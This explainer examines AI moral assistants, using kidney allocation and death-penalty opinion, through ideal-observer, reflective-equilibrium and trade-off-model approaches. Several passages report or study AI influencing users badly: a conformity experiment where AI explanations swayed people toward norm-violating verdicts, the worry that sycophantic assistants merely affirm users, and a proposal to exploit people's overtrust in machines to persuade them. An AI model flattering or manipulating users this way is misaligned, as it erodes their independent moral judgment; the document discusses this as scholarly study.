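# Using AI to help people make better moral judgments and act on them

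## What does it mean to use AI to improve moral judgment instead of copying it?

Researchers on AI and moral improvement study whether AI can help people reach better moral judgments and act on them. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act, policy or person is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several kinds of moral assistant, meaning any AI system that helps someone with a moral judgment or action, and a few teams have built parts of one. Meanwhile, people have begun asking ordinary chatbots moral questions.

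### The surgeon at 3 a.m.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg retell a story they heard from a kidney transplant surgeon. A call woke him at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a donor, and he had to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He had only minutes, because the longer he took, the less likely the transplant was to succeed. He was groggy, had no time to look at the charts, and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

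Suppose one candidate is thirty and could expect decades of life from the kidney, while another is sixty and has waited four years longer. The likely benefit favours the younger patient, and fairness to people in the queue favours the older one. This is a moral trade-off, a choice in which morally relevant considerations favour different options, so someone has to weigh them. If the younger patient had also waited longer, both considerations would favour that patient and there would be no trade-off.

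People differ in how they approach such choices. People with utilitarian inclinations tend to judge an act by its total effect on welfare, so they would look for the patient who stands to gain the most. People with deontological inclinations tend to judge by rules and duties, such as keeping promises or respecting a queue, even when breaking the rule would produce more welfare overall. Few people hold either view as a worked-out theory.

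The surgeon can make a decision that is wrong by his own standards. He may not know a relevant fact, or he may have forgotten it. When there are many considerations on each side, he may get confused and lose track of some. Anger, disgust or fear can make him focus on a few facts, or on things that should not count at all, such as a patient's looks. He may also be biased, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take to include racial and gender prejudice, favouritism toward friends and family, and ordinary cognitive biases. More time would help, though it would not prevent all of these errors. Hospital ethics committees exist partly to slow such decisions down, but their members rarely have time to review everything either, and some listen more readily to certain colleagues than to others with equally good points.

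Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that these influences can be called errors, despite wide disagreement about morality, because nearly everyone already treats them as errors. People cite ignorance and bias when they criticise their opponents' moral views, even if they are slower to look for the same faults in their own. The standard therefore comes from the people it applies to. It does not settle much in a live dispute, since each side will accuse the other of bias. Strong feeling is also not always a distortion, because disgust or sympathy can alert someone to a feature of a situation that deserves attention. But the standard gives the builders of a moral assistant a goal that does not require them to decide which moral theory is true.

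### Acting well, predicting judgments and improving them

The phrase "moral AI" covers projects with different aims. One is to make the AI itself act acceptably. This is pressing for large language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots. Anthropic states in its constitution for its Claude models that it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent". Such a system might behave very well without changing its users' moral judgment.

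Another aim is to imitate the judgments people actually make, including their errors. A system with a record of every kidney the surgeon has allocated on nights like this one could predict his next choice perfectly only by reproducing his mistakes. If he favors patients he likes, its predictions must favor them too. If he neglects how long someone has waited because he is tired, the system must also give waiting time too little weight, because giving it the proper weight would make the system wrong about what he will choose.

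Better data removes part of the problem. A system that learns from choices people make in an experiment will predict what the surgeon would say when less tired and less hurried. But people are still subject to ignorance and prejudice in an experiment. They also judge the same case differently on different days, or when the wording changes, and a system that accurately imitates them would reproduce these flaws too.

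Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a system that aims to correct people's moral judgments. It predicts what a person would judge without ignorance, confusion or bias, and uses the prediction to help that person. They compare the difference between raw and corrected judgments to the linguist's distinction between performance and competence. A tired speaker garbles sentences despite knowing the grammar. Similarly, they think a person's morality is better represented by the judgments that person would make if nothing misled them.

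In their version, the surgeon still decides. He first judges that patient A should get the kidney, then consults a system that has learned from his own choices in hundreds of hypothetical conflicts between patients. If the corrected prediction matches his judgment, he has some reason to be more confident. If it differs, he has reason to think again, or to call a colleague if time allows.

Correction is harder to check than imitation. An imitator's prediction is wrong if the surgeon chooses someone else. A corrected prediction concerns a judgment that nobody has made, so a mismatch with the surgeon's actual choice might mean that he erred or that the system did. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared large language models' answers with human judgments on kidney allocation and found systematic differences. The models of that time were therefore poor imitators in these cases, but the differences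 are not evidence that they corrected human errors, because the models may have made different errors.

A single project sometimes has all three aims. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* summarises a grant to a Duke University team that hoped to build human moral factors into AI, to have future systems act ethically, and to let people compare their own judgments with the system's output and notice where they had been partial or had overlooked something. These goals are compatible, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. For example, a model that accurately predicts a bigot's judgments would be good at imitation but would make bad decisions if a hospital let it allocate kidneys.

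### Judging and acting

Someone can also judge well and then act badly. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, trace moral failure to separate weaknesses, and their examples show that the remedies would have to differ. A person who wants to recycle a cup may throw it in the wrong bin because she does not know what it is made of. A committed egalitarian may have all the facts and still let a racist intuition distort his judgment. A person who sincerely opposes violence may still lash out because of weakness of will or, as one study of married couples suggested, partly because of low blood sugar.

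Facts will help the recycler and may help the egalitarian, but the person who lashes out already knows it is wrong. Self-interest can also keep people from acting on their judgment. A surgeon might conclude that the sicker patient has the stronger claim and still choose the healthier one, because a failed operation would hurt his record. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that moral judgment leads to action largely through emotion, and they cite patients with certain kinds of brain damage who know how they should behave but don't do it. To help people act on their judgments, they suggest other kinds of tools, such as a sensor that detects a state associated with aggression and advises the wearer to put off a difficult conversation.

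Some systems only help people act on moral judgments they have already made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) considers AI that enforces a rule people have already agreed on, such as a company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. The AI does not decide whether forced labour is wrong, but it would supposedly apply the ban more consistently than managers with a stake in the outcome. Such a system would enforce a bad rule as efficiently as a good one, so its value depends on the judgment of the people who chose the rule.

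### From the ideal observer to the chatbot

The idea that we can correct a judgment by asking how a better-placed judge would see the matter is much older than AI. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth developed an influential modern version of it. His "ideal observer" is an imagined judge who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Later writers often shorten the list to informed, rational and impartial. Critics objected that no human being could fit the description. Giubilini and Savulescu responded by proposing an AI that would come closer.

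Early machine ethics, the attempt to program morality into computers, was mainly concerned with making machines behave well rather than improving human judgment. Top-down designs started from general principles and applied them to cases. The best-known example, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. These laws give no usable answer when a robot can protect a victim only by injuring the attacker. Philosophers' principles worked little better, because a computer cannot work out every long-run consequence of an act, and absolute rules yield verdicts most people reject, such as Kant's apparent view that one may not lie even to save a friend from a murderer. Bottom-up designs tried to learn morality from large numbers of human judgments about cases. They avoided choosing a moral theory, but they needed a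 great deal of data and could not explain their verdicts in terms people would recognise as reasons.

Savulescu and Maslen's *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015) proposes an AI that would monitor a person's surroundings and bodily state, point out biases, and advise on the right course of action according to the person's own values. The user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. The system rates how far each available option upholds or compromises each value, from 1 to −1, and multiplies the rating by the weight. In their example, a user gives 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to obeying the law and 0 to protecting the environment. If the system simply adds up the results, an option that harms nobody, breaks the law and ruins a wetland scores 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, however bad the damage to the wetland is.

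The proposal includes some correction of the user's judgment. Savulescu and Maslen held that sleep deprivation makes people more likely to reach utilitarian decisions, and their system would warn a tired user that his present view might not match his more enduring principles. But the system would also adjust the weights of his principles to fit what he does, which brings it closer to imitation. If he kept sacrificing fairness to convenience, the system would treat fairness as less important to him.

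In 2017, Giubilini and Savulescu developed this idea as an "artificial moral advisor", an assistant that recommends actions based on values the user supplies. A team at Duke took a more experimental approach and had used kidney exchanges as a test case since 2015. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes the two-year project the team began in July 2018 with a $205,147 grant. The researchers wanted to measure how ignorance, bias and fatigue damage moral judgments, to compare and combine different people's judgments, and to learn how to present information so that decision-makers become more receptive to guidance. The technology publication eWeek reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later gave the Duke researchers $1 million for work on predicting human moral judgments.

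In August 2021, staff at the Templeton World Charity Foundation wrote in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* (2021) that technology with a moral compass was perhaps decades away. ChatGPT appeared fifteen months later. By early 2026 it had 900 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that roughly one in four of all adults use them every day.

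It is less clear how many of these people want moral advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from about 639,000 users and found that in about 6 per cent of the conversations, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of nine topics, but not among the four largest, which were health, work, relationships and money. That probably understates the moral content, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a question about whether to leave a sick partner would count as one about relationships. The general chatbots these people consult start from whatever they learned in training, whereas the assistants the philosophers designed start from a list of weights the user has set or a model of the user's past choices.

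### A system that can improve values can also replace them

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare an AI that corrects moral judgments to satellite navigation, which drivers rightly trust even when their instincts disagree. The comparison is reassuring because drivers choose their destination and can tell on arrival whether the directions were good, but people's moral goals may themselves need correcting.

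Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, imagines a man called John who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. If John acts from an unconscious bias that he would disown, an adviser built on his stated values might help him. But if he knows his reasons and stands by them, he can give justice the maximum weight and still hold that Chinese people do not count. He then takes the system's report that the victim is Chinese as a reason to stay silent, so an assistant that defers entirely to his values does not improve his judgment.

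Klincewicz would instead give John a system that argues with him from Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, so that he has to face the conflict between those theories and his racism. He thinks this respects John's autonomy, since John remains free to reject the arguments. He also expects the system to succeed where a human critic would fail, because people often trust automated systems more than they should, and he recommends taking advantage of that. But the same misplaced trust would also make a system with worse values than John's more persuasive, and a decent person could lose an argument to it.

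There is some evidence that AI advice can influence people even when it is bad. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 165 people, modelled on Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which participants heard a group give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. In the new experiment, participants faced moral dilemmas and saw answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms. These answers came from a human majority, an AI that answered briefly, or an AI that also explained its choices. The AI that explained its choices swayed participants about as much as the human majority did. Answers in a single experiment don't establish a value shift, which is a change in a person's moral views that comes from interacting with an assistant, but they show that an AI's reasons can move people toward verdicts most would reject.

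A person who has undergone such a shift may have trouble noticing it. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a version of this worry, the bootstrapping problem, for drugs that alter moral dispositions: anyone who takes one must assess the change with the same faculties it altered. They argue that an external adviser is easier to inspect, but concede that this does not resolve the problem, because users would assess its advice by the same values they had given it. The problem is worse if the adviser changes those values. If months of consultation had moved the surgeon's way of weighing age against waiting time closer to the assistant's, he could not treat their agreement as evidence that he was right.

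## By what standard is one moral judgment better than another?

If the surgeon cannot rely on his AI assistant's agreement, he needs another standard for his judgments, and so do researchers who want to know whether the assistant has improved them. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) criticizes moral assistants for usually resting on ethical assumptions that nobody has made explicit. He discusses a logic program in which a duty can override a calculation of consequences because the designers ranked duties first. The program offers no way to argue about whether that ranking is right.

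Philosophers have proposed several standards, which can lead to different answers in the same case. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, links public support for the death penalty to two beliefs: that some crimes deserve death whether or not the punishment does any good, and that executions deter potential criminals. Suppose a voter who supports the death penalty for murder holds both beliefs. Evidence could show that she is wrong about deterrence, but it is less obvious what could show that she is wrong about what murderers deserve.

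### A judge who knows everything

According to Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, calling the death penalty right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. This observer is a normal human being apart from her ideal qualities. She would know how many murders executions prevent and how many innocent people they kill, and she could picture both the victim's last hour and the prisoner's years of waiting.

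Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth wanted the ideal observer to know all the facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because a criterion of relevance would already contain a moral view. For example, someone who decides that a defendant's age, but not his star sign, is relevant to his sentence is already making a moral judgment.

Philosophers use the ideal observer in two ways. For Firth, "right" means what she would approve of, so she cannot be mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the weaker claim that her approval is evidence of what is right, much as a good witness's report is evidence of a robbery that would have happened anyway. Both views face objections. If her approval makes the death penalty right, it is hard to say why she approves. If she approves because the punishment is fair, then its fairness seems to be what makes it right, and if she has no reason,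 her approval looks arbitrary. If her approval is only evidence, someone can ask why being informed, rational and impartial should lead a judge to the moral truth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that such a judge should know what is wrong if anyone does, which is plausible but leaves open whether anyone knows.

Ideal observers might also disagree. Two of them could know the same facts while one was merciful and the other severe, since both temperaments are normal. It would then be false that every ideal observer would approve of the death penalty, and also false that every ideal observer would disapprove, so the voter and her abolitionist neighbour would both be mistaken. Firth's defenders can reply that the theory at least makes sense of their disagreement. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that it allows for genuine moral disagreement,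 which theories that tie moral claims to someone's state of mind often struggle to do. The voter and her neighbour contradict each other because they make opposing claims about how the same kind of observer would react, rather than just reporting their own attitudes.

Giubilini and Savulescu give up this advantage. They call their version of the ideal observer "quasi-relativistic" because their artificial moral advisor starts from the user's principles. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". The user's principles determine which facts the system collects, which solves the problem of relevance. But the system would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, and the voter's advisor and her neighbour's can now give opposite advice and both be correct.

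To prevent that, Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts install "moral filters", for example against advice to kill or steal. They defend the filters on the practical ground that liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life, whatever moral theories their citizens hold. But the filters could be too blunt for the voter who wants to know when the state may kill, since Giubilini and Savulescu concede that an early version could not advise on when killing is justified. They also reject moral relativism as a theory, and hope that later versions will help users toward more objective moral codes, perhaps even by persuasion. An advisor that did so would need a standard besides the user's principles.

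### What the voter would think if she knew more

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's standard is the voter's own corrected judgment, the one she would reach if nothing misled her. They take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. When the Court struck down Georgia's system of capital punishment in *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) wrote a separate opinion agreeing with the result. He argued that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they were informed about it. This claim became known as the Marshall hypothesis.

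By 1976, 35 states had passed new death penalty laws. In *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall admitted that these laws were relevant to what Americans found acceptable but denied that they settled what Americans would accept if informed. He cited a new study, *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (Vidmar and Sarat, 1976), as confirming his hypothesis about informed opinion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also call the hypothesis confirmed.

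*Executing the Innocent* (Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, 2001) describes an experiment in which researchers questioned 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, and gave each person one of four essays. One attacked the claim that executions deter crime. Another described racial and economic discrimination, botched executions and the psychological effects of years on death row. A third combined the two, and a control essay covered an unrelated topic. Support for the death penalty fell substantially, but the information did not bring a majority to oppose it. The session took an hour, with no time for discussion.

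More time did not reliably produce a bigger change. In 1981 Vidmar and Dittenhoffer had Canadian undergraduates read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discuss it in groups. About half supported the death penalty beforehand; afterwards 24 per cent did and 71 per cent opposed it. But the study had only 39 students. Bohm, Clark and Aveni later followed 190 students in Alabama through a course on the death penalty that met for two hours a day for four weeks. Support fell modestly, and most still favoured executions at the end.

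One explanation is that many of them were not relying on facts about deterrence. Cochran's *Marshall Hypotheses* lists among Marshall's predictions that information will not move people who support the death penalty as retribution. In a survey of 500 Californians, Ellsworth and Ross found that most said they would keep their view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence.

Clarke and colleagues think Marshall conceded too much. A retributivist who holds that the guilty deserve to die also relies on a factual premise, that the people the state executes are guilty. In a small pilot study, they gave participants information about wrongful convictions. Support for the death penalty weakened among people at every level of initial support, though only a few changed their view dramatically. The study used a convenience sample, so it is a reason to run a better experiment and little more.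 Their argument is stronger than this evidence, because even a judgment about desert usually depends on some fact that could turn out to be false.

A further difficulty with these experiments, and with any assistant that "informs" its user, is that someone has to choose the information. All the essays about the death penalty in the Amherst study were critical of it, so the fall in support might show what informed citizens think, or only that one-sided essays persuade people. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, point out that earlier tests all presumed an objective set of facts. But in 1976 the facts were in dispute. The economist Isaac Ehrlich had estimated that each execution might have saved eight lives, and Marshall answered that the effect disappeared without the last five years of data. Marshall may well have been right, but anyone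 briefing voters would have had to take a side or explain the disagreement.

Even with agreed facts, there may be no single view the voter would hold if she were better informed. If she first reads about a botched execution and then meets a victim's family, she may end up opposing the death penalty; if she has the same experiences in the opposite order, she may end up supporting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, one study found that the order and framing of cases affected even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect.

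Someone who favours the person's own standards can accept this. If nearly all the informed versions of the voter agree, she has a strong reason to adopt their judgment. If they split, her values do not settle the question, and an honest assistant would tell her so rather than choose one version's judgment for her.

### Judgments that fit together

Suppose the voter also believes that the state should never risk an innocent life. Her two convictions are now hard to reconcile, and she can improve her position without consulting anyone, by revising one of them. The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

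Rawls began with considered judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose from the answer. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she looks for principles that match these judgments and smooths out the irregularities. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar that describes what a speaker already knows, which is similar to the linguistic comparison Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use for corrected judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology, economics and other fields. She may then reject convictions she began with. Nobody could consider every argument, so wide equilibrium is an ideal that people can only approach.

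Fit counts for less if the beliefs only seem to support one another. The philosopher Norman Daniels required that background theories rest on something besides the judgments they are meant to support. If the voter believes in deterrence mainly because she already wants murderers executed, that belief adds nothing to her case. The same may have been true of the Californians who would have kept their view without deterrence.

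Giubilini and Savulescu think their advisor could help with both kinds of equilibrium by giving advice its user dislikes. If a person has told it to maximise welfare, it might advise him to give away half his income. He could then accept a stronger duty to give, decide to give a third instead, or conclude that he was never a utilitarian.

An obvious problem with judging moral views by their coherence is that a person can hold racist principles, racist judgments about cases and a racist theory of history that all support one another. Critics of reflective equilibrium imagine a more extreme case, in which someone's considered judgment is that random killing is a duty. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected more generally that nobody has shown that a person's most confident judgments are the most credible.

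Defenders reply that this objection applies mostly to narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium requires the bigot to consider the history, the biology and the best arguments for equality, and few bigoted views would survive that. If a bigot's views did, defenders would treat him like a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism, whose conclusions are unreasonable even though he followed the procedure. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts that even a well-informed person who has searched conscientiously for equilibrium may not be justified in holding the principles he reaches.

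So coherence alone does not make a judgment good. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgments they felt unsure about, which could make matters worse. A man on the far right might feel a faint pull toward equality while being quite certain of his other views. An assistant that kept only his confident judgments would discard the ones most likely to change his mind.

### Moral truth, and who would know it

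Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, even people who are informed, calm and consistent. If the death penalty is wrong in this sense, the voter is mistaken even if every better-informed version of her would support it. Marshall made a similar legal argument in his opinions. Besides predicting what informed citizens would think, he held that an excessive punishment is unconstitutional even if the public favours it.

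This standard rules out the coherent bigot's judgments, since his principles are false. But to use it, the builders of an assistant need some way to find out what is true or who is likely to know. In medicine that is often possible. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) gives the example of two dermatologists who disagree about a mole, where a biopsy can show which of them is right. No such test can settle whether the death penalty is wrong, and moral philosophers disagree about cases, about principles and about what morality is. An early system called MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

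Machine learning researchers sometimes appeal to the Condorcet jury theorem to suggest that a crowd could do better than an expert. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly, and they judge independently. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, and with more people the figure approaches 100. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time.

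With blurred photographs of faces, researchers can use clear photographs of the same people to check which situation they are in. They could try something similar in ethics by starting with cases that nearly everyone finds easy. But a controversial case may raise questions that the easy ones don't. People who agree that murder is wrong disagree about executing murderers because they weigh desert, mercy and the risk of error differently. Schuster and Kilov conclude that crowdsourcing does not give people who disagree a good reason to defer to a system's controversial verdicts.

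Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, are more hopeful. They argue that moral disagreement is no deeper than disagreement in other fields, that much of it concerns facts, and that nearly everyone agrees on some points, such as that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong. They say that when experts differ, a sensible person consults more than one, as she would about surgery. They also think a layperson can recognise an expert by how often the expert answers moral questions correctly, or by how well people who took the expert's advice are doing.

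The first test is circular where it matters most, because the voter would need to know the right answer about the death penalty before she could score anyone on it. The second is less circular, but she must still decide what counts as doing well morally. The better suggestion is that a moral expert can explain the reasons for different courses of action. People can often recognise a good argument that they could not have found themselves. A glib argument can fool them too, but they can at least examine it.

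### More facts, more perspectives

If nobody can check whether a verdict is right, we can still assess how the person reached it. By this standard, the voter judges better if she knows more of the facts, has considered how the matter looks to prisoners and victims' families, and can state the best reasons against her own view. Her verdict need not change. Some of the Alabama students may have judged better after their course, even though they still supported executions, because they now understood what they were supporting.

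Richter argues that critical judgment develops when friends and teachers question a person's ideas, and he worries that sycophantic assistants remove this resistance by mainly affirming what their users think. That would count against an assistant under a process standard, even if the user's opinions happened to be right.

A person can follow a good process and still reach an appalling conclusion. An official might consult everyone affected by a cruel policy, weigh every objection and still go ahead with it. Ideas about what makes a process good also contain moral views. Someone who decides that voters should hear from prisoners' families, or from animal advocates in a debate about farming, has decided whose interests count.

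The usual defence is that better information and wider perspectives make serious errors less likely, though they don't rule them out. This defence is strong for facts, because hardly anyone thinks ignorance improves a judgment. It is weaker for reflection, because philosophers who reflected were still influenced by the order in which they read the cases. Rodríguez-López and Rueda stress another benefit, understanding, by which they mean seeing how the considerations fit together. A person who understands why she holds a view can explain it to those it affects and can tell when a new case is different, which she could not do if she had merely adopted a correct verdict.

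### Who may choose the standard?

The builders of an assistant might find a standard they could defend well and still lack the right to build it into a system that serves everyone. Marshall's critics could have made this complaint against him. Thirty-five legislatures had voted for the death penalty, and he countered their votes with a prediction of what citizens would think if they knew more. Even if he predicted correctly, the citizens had not actually made that judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that governments could base policies on what the public would believe under better conditions, and they acknowledge that this would be controversial.

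Schuster and Kilov separate two reasons a person might have for accepting a decision she disagrees with. She may have grounds to think the decision-maker knows better, as with a surgeon, or she may think the procedure was fair, as when her candidate loses an election. They are concerned with reasonable disagreement, where both sides hold moral outlooks that are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and individual rights. This excludes the bigot who would deny others their rights, but probably includes both the voter and her abolitionist neighbour.

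In their view, the main current methods for giving AI systems values provide neither kind of reason on controversial questions. They examine learning from crowds, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written set of principles. Asking the public for input does not make a system legitimate, just as a government could not replace an election with a survey.

The problem is more serious when many people use the same system. Human drivers make different choices about whom to endanger in a crash, so the risk falls more or less at random. If self-driving cars all favoured passengers over pedestrians, pedestrians would always bear the extra risk. Likewise, a surgeon who gives too little weight to waiting time affects only his own patients, but a system with the same flaw, used by every transplant centre, would disadvantage the same patients everywhere.

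The argument has less force against an assistant that only advises, because the voter can ignore her assistant, whereas a pedestrian cannot ignore a car. Its force also depends on what the builders put into the assistant. Rawls hoped that people with different moral and religious doctrines would agree on some political principles, each for their own reasons. A filter against helping with murder could probably win that kind of agreement, but a built-in view of the death penalty could not.

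### What an experiment can measure

Process is the easiest of these standards to measure. Researchers who ran the Alabama course again could test what the students knew, count the considerations they raised, and ask opponents of the death penalty whether the students had stated the case against it fairly. Experimenters can also measure coherence, at least in its narrow form, by checking whether a person's verdicts contradict her stated principles or change when only the wording of a case changes. Wide reflective equilibrium can't be measured, because nobody can check her views against every relevant argument.

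A person's own standards are harder to measure. Experimenters can compare the judgments she makes when tired and when rested, or before and after she learns a fact, and ask her weeks later which she stands by. This gives them only a rough idea of what she would think under better conditions. It also cannot fully show whether an assistant corrected her judgment or changed her values, because she may stand by the new judgment just as firmly in either case.

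Experiments cannot measure moral truth directly. They also cannot measure how close a judgment comes to an ideal observer's, because no such observer exists. A researcher who marks answers right or wrong has put moral views into the answer key. This does little harm if the question is about torturing children for fun, but a great deal of harm if it is about the death penalty. People's ratings of an AI's moral advice measure only how good the advice seems to them. Surveys can show whether the public accepts a system's values, but acceptance does not establish legitimacy, because people sometimes accept unfair procedures and reject fair ones.

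## How is a model of a person's moral trade-offs built?

An assistant that works from a person's own values needs a description of those values that also covers cases the person has never considered. Savulescu and Maslen would have users provide this description by giving each of their values a weight, but few people know their weights. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Many said their decisions were best described as giving each fact about a patient a weight and comparing the totals. When asked about the weights, these participants could say only which facts mattered more.

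Researchers therefore usually infer a person's trade-offs from her choices. They show her many pairs of options, record which one she picks, and fit a trade-off model, a statistical model that predicts how a person or group weighs moral considerations against one another. At this stage the model also reproduces her biases, and removing them is a separate step.

### Principles, cases and a mixture of both

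Top-down designs are hard to apply when their principles conflict. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven duties, including fidelity, justice and beneficence, and held that any of them can give way to another. A computer given only this list cannot work out which duty should take priority in a particular case.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a bottom-up design in which perhaps 1,000 people each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and then judge 100 problems that other people wrote. The system would train on 90 per cent of the cases, and researchers would test it on the rest. It needs this much data because it starts with no assumptions about what matters morally, so even the difference between "a" and "the" could predict a verdict. Schuster and Kilov discuss a working system, Delphi, whose developers trained a language model on crowdsourced moral judgments. It answers a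 phrase such as "lying to a friend" with a short verdict such as "it's wrong".

Hybrid methods take the relevant considerations from people and learn from cases how to weigh them. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early example, a prototype adviser for health care workers. It uses four duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that would help her. A medical ethicist rates how strongly each duty bears on each possible response, such as accepting the refusal or trying again to persuade her, and says which response is right overall. The program then looks for a rule that derives all the ethicist's verdicts from the ratings, and uses it to predict what the ethicist would advise in new cases.

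Much of the moral judgment in MedEthEx happens before the program receives any input, since someone must first decide how seriously a response violates autonomy. The Duke team's kidney method, also a hybrid, is less demanding for the people it learns from. Its features are mostly plain facts about patients, such as years on the waiting list, and participants only choose between two patients.

### Deciding which facts may count

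The Duke method begins by asking people which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney and which should not. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people online for four features of each kind. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. Age came up 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that should not. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, and general health 44 and 9. Dependants (18 and 5) and criminal records (9 and 4) came up far less often.

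These counts show what people thought of, which is not the same as what they would accept. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Freedman and colleagues also point out that many more people might have accepted criminal records as a factor if asked directly.

For that reason, the fuller version of the method that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe adds two steps. Researchers edit the list by merging duplicates, clarifying vague entries and adding features that philosophers have proposed. Then they ask new participants whether they agree with the edited list and would add or remove anything, and repeat this if necessary. In the preliminary results, the features fell into three groups.

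| Participants' view | Features |
|---|---|
| Most said it should count | Urgency of need, time on the waiting list, chance of success, age, current health, life expectancy, quality of life after the transplant, smoking, alcohol and drug abuse |
| Most said it should not count | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth, reliance on government assistance |
| Disputed | Mental health, criminal record, number of child or elderly dependants |

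A survey like this keeps researchers from simply imposing their own list of features. It cannot establish which features really are relevant, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't claim that it does. The features can overlap. For example, someone who says that age should count may care only about how many years the patient has left. Researchers can find out by varying age and life expectancy separately.

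### Making the considerations conflict

The next step is to construct cases in which the features favour different choices. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) give an example in *AI Methods in Bioethics*. Patient A is 34, has two dependants and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependant and has no history of drinking. Someone who chooses A has given age and dependants more weight than alcohol, at least when the differences are this large. By changing one number at a time, researchers can find out how much more A would need to have drunk for the person to choose B instead.

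Adding features or values quickly increases the number of possible comparisons. Freedman and colleagues used three features with two values each, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, few enough to show every pair to every participant. A later study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), used five features with four to six values each, which makes 5.76 million possible comparisons. Nobody can answer more than a tiny fraction of those, so researchers pick pairs at random or look for the most informative ones.

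On the team's website, participants could also flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. This helps show which differences they consider significant. If someone flips a coin between patients who would gain 20 and 22 years of life, but chooses a patient who would gain 30 years over one who would gain 20, then a ten-year difference matters to her but a two-year difference doesn't. However, a coin flip may mean that she thinks the two claims are equally strong, or that she finds them so different in kind that she doesn't want to rank them.

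### From choices to weights

The standard model gives each patient a score, U, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ could be the number of years a patient stands to gain, and w₁ how much each year counts. The probability that the person chooses patient A over patient B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

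Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. This is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players.

Suppose the surgeon's choices yield a weight of 0.05 for each expected year of life, 0.3 for each dependant and 1.3 for a patient he knows well. Patient A would gain 20 years of life, has no dependants and is someone the surgeon knows well. Patient B would gain 30 years, has two dependants and is a stranger.

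U_A = (0.05 × 20) + (0.3 × 0) + 1.3 = 2.3

U_B = (0.05 × 30) + (0.3 × 2) + 0 = 2.1

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55

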